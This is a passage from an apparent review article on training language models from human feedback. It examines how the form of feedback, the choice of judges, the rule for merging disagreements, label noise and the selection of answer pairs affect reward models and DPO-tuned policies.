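The reward model trained on written justifications scored 88.1, well below the others. This does not show that asking for reasons was harmful, because that model had to write a comparison and then name a winner, while the others only scored each answer. When HelpSteer2-Preference trained the same kind of model to name the winner without giving reasons, it scored 90.0. More than half of the gap between 88.1 and the 92.7 for weighted preferences therefore remained without the reasons. Using up to three justifications per pair scored two points higher than using one. The justifications averaged about 100 words and had no fixed structure, and HelpSteer2-Preference notes that a larger or more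 structured set could give a different result.

This experiment also tests only one use of reasons, teaching a model to write them. Having to explain a choice may also improve the choice, as it might have for Nakano's contractors. HelpSteer2 had no comparison group to test this, because all its judges wrote justifications.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later made better use of judges' written comments in *RLBFF*. They used the HelpSteer3 data, for which up to three people had written a paragraph about each answer. They had a language model turn these comments into yes-or-no verdicts on particular qualities, such as "code readability: no". They kept a verdict only if the other judges had named a similar quality, which reduced 1.2 million verdicts to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority view agreed with the extracted verdict 89% of the time.

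The researchers trained one reward model on these verdicts and compared it with another trained on preferences for the same prompts and answers. They used RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two harder tests that depend mostly on correctness:

| Feedback and how the reward model used it | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts, with the most relevant quality named for each kind of question | 83.6 | 76.3 |
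| Yes-or-no verdicts, with accuracy named for every question | 81.9 | 70.9 |

Part of the advantage came from telling the model during the test what to look for. When it was given one fixed quality to look for throughout, the gap fell from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. The same preferences could also produce higher-scoring models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a reward model trained only on the multilingual pairs scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, and one trained only on the English pairs scored 73.7 on JudgeBench. Each score beat the fixed-quality version's on the same test, though no single preference model beat it on both. The choice of training pairs therefore mattered about as much as the form of the feedback.

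*RLBFF* also tuned a policy with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 55.6 on a newer version of Arena Hard. The same policy scored 47.5 when tuned with the preference model and 44.0 before tuning. But this test used a different kind of reward model, which reasons in writing before giving a verdict, so the form of the feedback was not the only difference.

Such reasoning can help even when people supply only preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a reward model that wrote a critique before scoring reached 82.7 on RM-Bench, against 78.5 for a plain scorer trained on all the same pairs. The researchers started the critique-writing model from one already trained to reason, after failing to make the method work with the plain scorer's base model. The model wrote the critiques itself, so the result is little evidence of the value of collecting reasons from people.

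### Marks on parts of an answer

A single verdict on a long answer does not show which sentence was at fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; false or unsupported statements; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. During PPO, the policy received rewards for relevance and accuracy as it finished each phrase or sentence, and a reward for completeness at the end.

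The same group of workers also gave preferences between whole answers to the same questions. Both tasks took about six minutes per question and paid the same, so the researchers controlled for labour unusually well. However, workers compared four answers per question, which gave six pairs, but marked errors in only one. They therefore had less time for each answer when comparing.

Training on error marks brought the clearest gains on the qualities it was designed to improve. People who evaluated the finished models found fewer errors of both marked kinds after this training. They also judged that model's answers more complete on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%. The difference in overall quality was smaller. Its answers were better on 30.5% of 200 questions, worse on 24.5% and tied on the rest. That is 61 wins and 49 losses, and 110 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at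 least that uneven about three times in ten. The evaluators were also the workers who had supplied the training feedback, and they looked for the same kinds of error.

Wu and colleagues ran another experiment that helps explain the result. An existing toxicity detector scored a model's text either once, at the end, or after every sentence. The average toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with a single reward and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence. The detector was the same in both cases, so rewards for individual sentences can help without any new information from people. The question-answering experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the workers' marks. The preference reward model was also weak. It predicted 57.2% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

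With separate rewards, the developer also has to decide how much weight to give each one, a choice the judge makes when giving an overall preference. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers from about 110 tokens to 75, but made them less accurate and less complete. We can't tell from the workers' marks which version they would have preferred.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people marked passages they liked or disliked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers, and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a preference pair, with the new version as the chosen answer and the previous version as the rejected one. The 277 marked answers yielded 1,303 pairs.

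Human evaluators compared the resulting model with one tuned on ordinary choices between two answers. Their judgements gave the models Elo ratings of 1634 and 1465 respectively, which means the first would win about 73% of direct comparisons. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 263 human comparisons across seven models, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points.

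The larger number of pairs explains little of this gain. When the researchers cut the 1,303 pairs to 277, to match the other condition, the rating fell only to 1620. But the answers had changed along with the form of feedback. The ordinary pairs contained two answers the Llama model wrote on its own, while the new pairs contained answers it had revised with a person's comments in its prompt. The models tuned on rewrites were also trained with a different loss, and started from a version that had already learned to imitate the finished rewrites. That version scored 1377, compared with 1383 for the original model, so imitation alone did not help.

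CH-Wang and colleagues did not compare their model with one tuned on rewrites made without human feedback. If Llama could improve its answers just as much when told only to revise them, the feedback would have contributed little. They say they have not yet tried having the model write the comments itself.

### What does the extra detail cost?

In these studies, richer feedback took little extra time. Judges told Whitfill and Slocum that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking passages in two answers and choosing between them took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for the choice alone. Judges spent most of their time reading, whichever kind of feedback they gave.

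If richer judgements take 9% longer, 100 of them take as long as 109 plain ones. If every doubling of comparisons added the 1.1 percentage points of reward-model accuracy that Stiennon and colleagues measured, 9% more comparisons would add less than 0.2 points. So on long answers, marking passages needs to help only a little to be worth the time. On the robot clips, where each comparison takes about four seconds, an annotator could make nine more comparisons in an extra 36 seconds.

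Ratings can be cheaper than choices. Five answers to one prompt need five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten choices. Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 on 46,500 choices. The choices cost more partly because they presented each pair of answers in both orders.

Forms of judgement differ in the computation and preparation they need, as well as in judges' time. HelpSteer2-Preference reports that training on an eight-processor machine took 8 hours for a preference model, 24 for a ratings model and 32 for a model that wrote justifications. A reward model that reasons in writing can need over 100 times as much computation per verdict as one that does not, which matters when tuning requires millions of verdicts. Before judges can mark errors, someone must also decide what counts as an error in each new kind of task.

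Detailed feedback is also harder to check. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, the judges agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47 after correcting for chance), but hardly at all on which passages to mark. The researchers argue that the marks may still be reliable, because the judges did not have to mark every fault and might have accepted one another's marks. To find out, a developer would have to show each judge the others' marks and ask whether they accept them, which would use up some of the time saved.

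## Does it matter who judges and how their disagreements are handled?

Judges disagree even when they give the same form of feedback on the same answers, so a developer has to decide whose judgements to collect and what to do when they conflict. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both choices in one set of human ratings and tuned seven language models on each version of the ratings.

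### One pool of answers, 1,095 judges

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a site for hiring research participants. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model had answered prompts about gender, some of which included an added instruction, such as to answer with empathy or as a believer in patriarchy. Each judge rated five items (each a prompt with one answer) drawn at random from 1,761. Judges used a five-point scale to rate how toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful each answer was. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, with about three judges per item.

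Even with items assigned at random, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend, the groups rated differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% above liberals', and Black participants' were 44% above White participants'. (The paper's abstract describes such figures as differences in the ratings themselves, but they are odds ratios.)

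Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1. On emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than models tuned on Black people's ratings. On toxicity, models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models tuned on men's.

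Women's harsher ratings alone would explain little of the last result, because the tuning data used the ratings only to pick the better answer in each pair. A group that finds every answer slightly more toxic therefore produces much the same preference pairs as a lenient group. The groups can produce different models only if they order the answers differently or if one orders them more consistently.

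Luck in which answers each group rated may also have contributed. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Two random sets of 690 ratings from this pool would have only about a third of their answers in common, so the two groups' models learned largely from different answers. Random assignment doesn't favour either group on average, but one group could still have received more instructive answers. Repeating the training on seven models does not remove this risk, because all seven learned from the same ratings.

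Using GPT-4o-mini to score the answers is a further difficulty. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, which is reasonable for detecting large differences. But if it scores emotional awareness more as a liberal would than as a conservative would, the model tuned on liberal ratings will score higher even if each group's model suits that group equally well. To test this, new conservative and liberal judges would have to evaluate both models.

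*PLURAL* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an evaluation closer to this, using training data built from a cross-country survey of values. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged answers from the models aligned with their country to be more representative of its values. This suggests that a model can learn a population's values in a way its members recognise, although the survey did not ask people to judge a model's answers.

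### Is disagreement a signal?

Ali and colleagues ran three further experiments on the same ratings. The first compared rating scales. Tuning on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untuned models, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a binary version. The researchers converted the five-point ratings to the shorter scales rather than collecting new ones. The binary version also left out every neutral rating, so it had less data as well as less detail.

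Another experiment compared training algorithms, using ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by only 0.020. DPO also lowered toxicity by about 0.146 when it used only the emotional-awareness ratings, so training affected more than the quality the judges had rated.

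The third experiment, on merging, has the most striking results. On 85% of items, the judges did not all give the same rating, though this includes differences as small as "agree" and "strongly agree". The researchers tried five ways of handling the conflicts. The paper does not report how many training examples each one produced, but its totals imply roughly how many toxicity ratings were left:

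| Merging rule | Toxicity ratings left | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One judge's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only items with full consensus | about 260 items | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal that voting and consensus filtering suppress. Lost data is a simpler explanation for the consensus filtering result. The filter removed about 85% of items, and probably a larger share of preference pairs, because a pair needs two usable answers. If consensus on one answer is unrelated to consensus on the other, both survive in only about 2% of pairs. Training on so few pairs would hardly change a model, whether or not disagreement is informative.

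The number of pairs also depends on how ratings of single answers became pairs for DPO. The supplement specifies that the higher-rated answer was accepted and the lower-rated one rejected, but not whether the same judge gave both ratings or what happened to ties. One judge can rarely have given both, because if each prompt had at most five answers, one for each instruction, fewer than 3% of judges would have seen two answers to the same prompt. If the researchers paired ratings across judges in every possible way, two answers with three ratings each would give up to nine pairs before merging and at most one afterwards.

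Averaging and majority voting make a fairer comparison because both leave one rating per item. Averaging lowered toxicity by 0.229 and voting by 0.158, a difference twice as large as the one between women's and men's ratings. However, averaging also discards disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. It does use every judge's rating, and with three judges it cuts the variance of random errors to a third, so it would help even if all disagreement were error.

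Majority voting works badly on a five-point scale with only two or three judges. When two judges disagree, or three give three different ratings, the vote is tied and the result is random. This may be why voting did little better than taking one judge's rating. Three judges choosing between two answers cannot tie, so the poor result for voting may not apply to ordinary preference pairs.

The comparison most relevant to disagreement is between keeping every rating separate and averaging them. The difference was only 0.013, and the unmerged data had three times as many ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using every judge's rating, but little evidence that preserving the conflicts between judges helps.

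### Agreement with the amount of data held fixed

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoided the problem of lost data by using sets of equal size. They drew four sets of 2,000 from the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with the same spread of agreement as the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set, then used each reward model to tune a small summarising model.

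The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the most accurate reward model and the best summaries, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst of both. The highest-agreement set produced a fairly accurate reward model, but tuning with that model did not improve two of the three summary scores. These scores measure how many words or phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, so they are a crude guide to quality.

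The reward models also seemed to learn different things from the different sets. The researchers compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. For relevance, the rank correlation was 0.74 with the spread and 0.51 with the highest-agreement set. For factual consistency with the article, it was 0.35 with the spread and 0.75 with the highest-agreement set. But the random sample, whose make-up was close to that of the spread, scored 0.69 on consistency. Such a large gap between two similar sets suggests that much of the pattern may be chance.

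Agreement in this experiment depended on the answers as well as the judges. People agree more when one summary is plainly better, so selecting for agreement mostly selects easy pairs. Merging judgements by keeping only unanimous verdicts therefore also changes which answers the model learns from. This fits the result for the highest-agreement set, since a reward model trained on easy pairs may learn only superficial signs of quality.

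### Votes, averages and contested answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why judges disagree. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers with four verdicts each, judges took opposite sides on 39% of pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight. The figure for HelpSteer2 was 24%. Three of the researchers examined 50 contested pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers were a cause in 14% and 24% of the pairs, respectively.

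If so, much of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, which more careful judging would not remove. Yet keeping all the verdicts did not make reward models more accurate. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels correctly predicted 66.3% of individual verdicts, compared with 64.8% for one trained on every verdict. The figures for HelpSteer2 were 68.3% and 67.8%. Training on every verdict made the model less confident, as expected, but no better at identifying which pairs were contested, and both versions did slightly worse than chance at this.

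Changing the model as well as the labels helped. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, wide where judges would disagree. It was about as accurate as the ordinary models and better than chance at finding contested pairs. They did not use these reward models to tune a policy, so it is unclear whether users would notice a difference.

*PrefMoE* (2026) found a similar dependence on the model in simulated control tasks. It kept the total number of preference pairs fixed while increasing the number of judges from 10 to 100. With more judges, the rewards learned by a model with a single shared encoder became much less useful, but a model that could send different kinds of preference to different sub-networks was hardly affected. A developer who hires a more varied panel may therefore see no benefit, or even some harm, if the reward model can learn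 only one set of tastes.

Merging rules can also pick different winners without anyone making a mistake. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, analyse RLHF as a voting system. Suppose six judges rank three answers A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
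| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A developer who first reduces the verdicts on each pair to a majority vote ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts A first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to every verdict instead ranks answers by their average share of the votes, as the Borda count does, and puts B first. The result holds exactly only if the vote shares are known for all pairs and each answer can have any score. With just two answers to a prompt, as in most preference data, both rules pick the same winner but still produce different score gaps.

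Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones that divide people. That may be desirable for an answer about politics but make a poem dull. Whether the Borda count is appropriate depends on why the developer asked people for their judgments, and in particular on whether those judgments, in Coyne's terms, serve as evidence or have authority of their own.

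Where a question has a correct answer, the developer can instead give more weight to better judges. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to classify text while estimating each judge's reliability from the labels alone. The method assumes that a judge either gives the label the model would predict or guesses at random, and it learns how often each judge guesses. On three sets of real crowd labels, it beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. However, the researchers had deliberately combined the most and least reliable workers, which left many errors for the method to correct. The tasks, such as spotting personal attacks, also had reference labels to check against and did not involve tuning on preferences.

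### How much harm do wrong labels do?

The value of better judges depends partly on how much labeling mistakes damage the model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured this damage on tuned policies. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They then used it to label pairs of answers from a smaller model, added errors at a chosen rate, and tuned the smaller model on those labels with DPO. They kept the prompts, answers and number of labels the same and repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

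The damage grew faster as errors became more common. Below an error rate of 30%, a ten-point increase lowered the win rate against the starting policy by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, and was harmful only when the labels were completely random.

Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one set of questions were wrong. A developer whose error rate is in the lower part of that range would gain only modestly from reducing random errors, while one near the top might gain more. But the experiment cannot measure the benefit of removing a bias that judges share, because the reward model that defined the truth also scored the finished policies, so any bias in it would count as quality.

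Gao and colleagues also compared a judge that erred at random with one that erred mostly on close pairs. At the same overall error rate, the policies did about equally well. Wu, by contrast, found that errors harmed a reward model far more when they fell on close pairs. Both results could be true, because Wu counted reversed preferences in a reward model while Gao and colleagues measured win rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training loss that estimates from features of each pair how likely its label is to be wrong. This would be useful if real judges' mistakes cluster on certain pairs.

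Another experiment changed labels that people had given. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model and reversed the labels that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. Policies trained with DPO on the original labels beat the starting policy 51.0% and 59.4% of the time, respectively. Policies trained on the altered labels did better on both datasets. The pairs were the same in both cases, so the labels must have caused the improvement. But a model chose which labels to reverse, and the changes may have made the labels more uniform and easier to learn as well as more correct.

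Other noise experiments measure only how well a model predicts labels, even when they tune a policy. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reversing 40% of the training labels lowered a DPO-tuned model's accuracy at ordering pairs of answers from 63.6% to 55.2%. That loss is substantial, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model's own answers became.

### Expertise, training and time

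Random errors are a poor substitute for real differences between judges. A food chemist makes fewer mistakes about stale bread than a passer-by, but may also want a more technical answer. We found no matched human experiment on expertise, though one may exist.

Suitable data exist. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair in MultiPref has two verdicts from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A researcher could tune one copy of a policy on the experts' verdicts and another on the crowdworkers', keeping the prompts, answers and number of verdicts the same. The dataset's standard test labels merge all four verdicts, so they would be a poor way to compare the results. New judges would have to evaluate the two policies, ideally with separate checks of factual accuracy.

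The closest controlled evidence on training judges comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), in which people compared stretches of behaviour in sequential decision tasks. In one experiment, the researchers trained people to judge by a particular rule. In another, they changed only the wording of the question. The new wording moved verdicts towards the intended rule, but the effect was statistically clear only for some rules and settings. This result supports Coyne's suspicion that judges may be answering different questions. However, the rules mostly concern how to value a sequence of actions, and the differences between them largely disappear when a judge compares single answers from a language model.

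The founding studies usually gave hired judges some screening or training, but did not tune a second policy on feedback from untrained judges for comparison. We also found no experiment with human judges that changed only the time spent on each judgement. The founding studies allowed anything from a few seconds to ten minutes, but for very different tasks.

Ali and colleagues had some of the data for such a test. Their judges spent about ten minutes on the whole survey, or at most two minutes for the five ratings on each item. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes. Together with other checks, this removed about a quarter of recruits. The researchers could have tuned a model on the rejected ratings too. But people who choose to hurry may differ from careful ones in other ways, so a proper test would assign time limits at random.

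### Ordinary users and a shared budget

Developers can also collect preferences without hiring anyone. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Users know what they wanted from their own question, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose having two models of different strength write the answers, so that careful users should favour the stronger model more often. They represent this as

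$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it 54% of the time. After 20 choices, these users would be hard to tell apart, with expected totals of 14 and 11 and a typical error of about 2. After 100 choices, the difference would usually be clear.

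Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness, discard the choices of careless users and tune on the rest. They report that this improves the tuned model. But the main version of the method assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, so it would mistake someone who carefully and consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers for a careless user and discard a real difference in taste. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which should reduce the problem.

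A developer who wants to represent several groups must also decide how many judgements to buy from each. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this for datasets in which people supply some labels and a model predicts the rest. Its method scores how accurately the labels represent each person's preferences, where 1 is perfect. It then buys the label expected to help most, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly and to any group the developer wants to prioritise.

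In one of their settings, the value of a given improvement for someone with a score $U$ is proportional to $(U + 0.5)^{-6}$. An improvement for someone at 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same one for someone at 0.9. Improvements for members of the priority group count double. With a budget for 20% of the labels, this setting closed 75–86% of the gap between policies tuned only on predicted labels and policies tuned only on true ones, measured by how well the policies predicted preferences.

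Ding and colleagues tuned these policies on simulated people's preferences. Their experiment therefore tests a way of dividing the budget, but it can't show how much real groups differ or whether those groups would prefer the resulting model's answers.

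## Does it matter which answers the judges are shown?

Judges can only choose among the answers they are shown. Those who choose accurately between strong answers may therefore produce a better model than those who choose just as accurately between weak ones, and researchers could easily mistake this for a difference in the quality of the judges.

People agree more readily when one answer in a pair is much better than the other, so such pairs can also make a panel look reliable. Before crediting a result to the judges, a researcher needs to know how much the choice of answers alone can change a model.

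### What DPO learns from a set of pairs

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that DPO would reach if it could minimise its loss perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y)$ is answer $y$'s share of the chosen answers to a prompt, and $\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y)$ is its share of the rejected ones. The symbol $\propto$ means the results need rescaling to add up to 1.

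A case with only two answers shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the starch answer, A, makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones, and the dry-air answer, B, makes up the rest. The derivation assumes that chosen and rejected answers are independent, so in 100 pairs A beats B 36 times (0.6 × 0.6) and B beats A 16 times (0.4 × 0.4). The other 48 pairs contain the same answer twice and add nothing to training. In the pairs that contain both answers, the odds on A are 36 to 16, or 2.25. Dividing A's ratio of chosen to rejected (1.5) by B's (0.67) gives the same number.

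DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's implicit scores predict those odds. Because $\beta$ multiplies the logarithm in each score, the policy's own odds of writing A instead of B must grow by a factor of $2.25^{1/\beta}$. If the starting policy writes each answer half the time, the results are:

| $\beta$ | Growth in the odds of A | Tuned policy writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% of the time |
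| 0.5 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 3,300 | 99.97% |

Judges affect the result only by sorting answers into chosen and rejected. If they guess, each kind of answer makes up the same share of both groups, and the policy does not change. Better judges can move good answers from the rejected group to the chosen one, but they cannot add good answers they were not shown.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. The formula alone does not imply this, because doubling an answer's share of the chosen group has the same effect as halving its share of the rejected group. They argue that replacing one kind of bad rejected answer with another mostly changes the ratio for answers that judges hardly ever choose, which tuning makes rare anyway. They also note that if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting policy writes the rejected answers, the tuned policy exactly reproduces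 the mix of chosen answers. They think it unreasonable to expect a model much better than its chosen answers, but the formula allows one when $\beta$ is 0.1, the value in their experiments. In the example, A makes up 60% of the chosen answers and nearly all of the tuned policy's.

### Better answers or a wider gap?

The experiments tested this more directly. Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt, had a reward model rank them from best to worst, and used DPO to tune Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from example answers. In one set of runs they always chose the best answer and varied the rejected one. In another they always rejected the worst answer and varied the chosen one. With about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, the scores on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, were as follows (the starting policy scored 12.7):

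| Quality of the answer that varied | As the rejected answer, against the best | As the chosen answer, against the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5 | – |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Best | – | 36.5 |

Varying the rejected answers changed the score by at most 2.9 points, while varying the chosen answers changed it by 10.7. Per point on the reward model's scale, the chosen answers had about five times the effect of the rejected ones. On a smaller set of prompts from another source, the ranges were 1.7 points for rejected answers and 5.7 for chosen ones.

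However, improving the chosen answer while always rejecting the worst one also widens the gap between them. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built four datasets that combined better or worse chosen answers with wide or narrow gaps. They then made two more by keeping the chosen answers and swapping in different rejected ones:

| Dataset | Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval |
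|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| The same chosen answers, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Better answers, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| The same chosen answers, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Worse answers, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Worse answers, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Raising the quality of both answers added 8.7 points when the quality gap between them was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow, with the gap kept about the same in each case. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers the same added only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

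These experiments are careful, and most results are based on three training runs, but no person judged any of the answers. The advantage of better chosen answers is clearest on AlpacaEval, where another AI model judges the results and may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Averaged across all five tests, which include maths and general knowledge, the UltraFeedback scores ranged over 4.4 points when the chosen answers varied and 2.3 when the rejected ones did. On that measure the chosen answers still mattered more, but only by a factor of about two.

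In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the chosen ones and used answers the policy generated during training as the rejected ones. They show mathematically that, for a small $\beta$, this is close to imitating the chosen answers. Their method scored 37.6, and plain imitation scored 35.8. These results suggest that, in this setting, the labels were useful mainly for finding answers worth imitating.

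### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training a model on pairs written by weaker models can improve it. If the model learned only by copying, such pairs should make it worse. They used DPO and started from the same version of Tülu 3 as Pan and colleagues. Nobody judged the answers. In every pair, the chosen answer came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion.

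The two Qwen models averaged 57.5 and 45.8 on 11 benchmarks. Tuning on their answers raised Tülu's average from 57.2 to 63.4. Tuning on Tülu's official preference data, for which GPT-4o had scored answers from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0. Tülu still rose to 59.3 when the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and an even smaller model wrote the rejected ones.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the pairs from their best dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its verdicts gave a score of 62.9. The size rule worked just as well, even though it ignored what the answers said. If a developer had paid experts to label these pairs, people would probably have credited the experts with the six-point gain.

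A simpler experiment shows how a model can go beyond its examples. Geng and colleagues took a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer and tuned it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. Imitating the chosen answers lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. A real network can learn from the pairs that more headings are better and apply this to answers it has never seen. Pan and colleagues have a theorem that DPO cannot make an answer more likely if it never appears in the pairs, but it assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which rules out this kind of generalization.

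Geng and colleagues tried every pairing of seven Qwen models and found that results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the starting policy's own, and made little difference after that. When the largest Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and one of the next two sizes down wrote the rejected ones, tuning made Tülu worse. They suspect that Tülu learned to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

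Both studies used the same algorithm and starting model, so those can't explain why Pan and colleagues saw continued gains from improving the chosen answers. The studies' different definitions of quality may explain part of it. Geng and colleagues changed which model wrote all the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues picked the top-scoring answer to each prompt from a mixed pool, which also selects for any style the reward model scores highly. Many of the lower-ranked answers may also have been worse than the starting policy's own, in which case both studies' results would lead us to expect gains from improving them. Scoring the starting policy's answers with the same reward model would test this.

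### Why do findings about the gap conflict?

Studies that select pairs by the size of the gap between the two answers disagree more sharply. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recommends wide gaps. If 55% of people prefer an answer, a single verdict for it enters the loss as though everyone did, and this distortion shrinks as people approach unanimity. The researchers trained a reward model on human verdicts from HH-RLHF, then kept the pairs whose two answers it scored furthest apart. GPT-4 judged a sample of pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on more than half, compared with fewer than 40% among the fifth with the narrowest. Models tuned on the selected pairs also did better when GPT-4 evaluated them.

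Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend narrow gaps. They kept the tenth of each dataset with the smallest gaps and tuned the same version of Tülu on it. For three of the four datasets, this scored higher on AlpacaEval than training on the full data, and for the fourth it nearly tied. Part of the benefit came from using less data, since a random tenth also beat the full Skywork dataset. The advantage over random selection was about one point.

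Their explanation is that a pair affects training most when the model has not yet separated its two answers. But they measured the gaps in a different model, which had already been preference-tuned. In the model they were about to train, every implicit gap started at zero.

The two studies also define a gap differently. Lin and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two answers' scores. Qi and colleagues subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, so a large negative difference counts as a very small gap. Both studies would therefore keep a pair in which the rejected answer scores much higher, Lin and colleagues because they count the gap as wide and Qi and colleagues because they count it as narrow. Such pairs could be common, because in most datasets the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used scored the rejected answer higher in 20–30% of pairs. Much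 of the "narrowest" tenth may therefore be pairs that were mislabelled or that the scoring model gets wrong.

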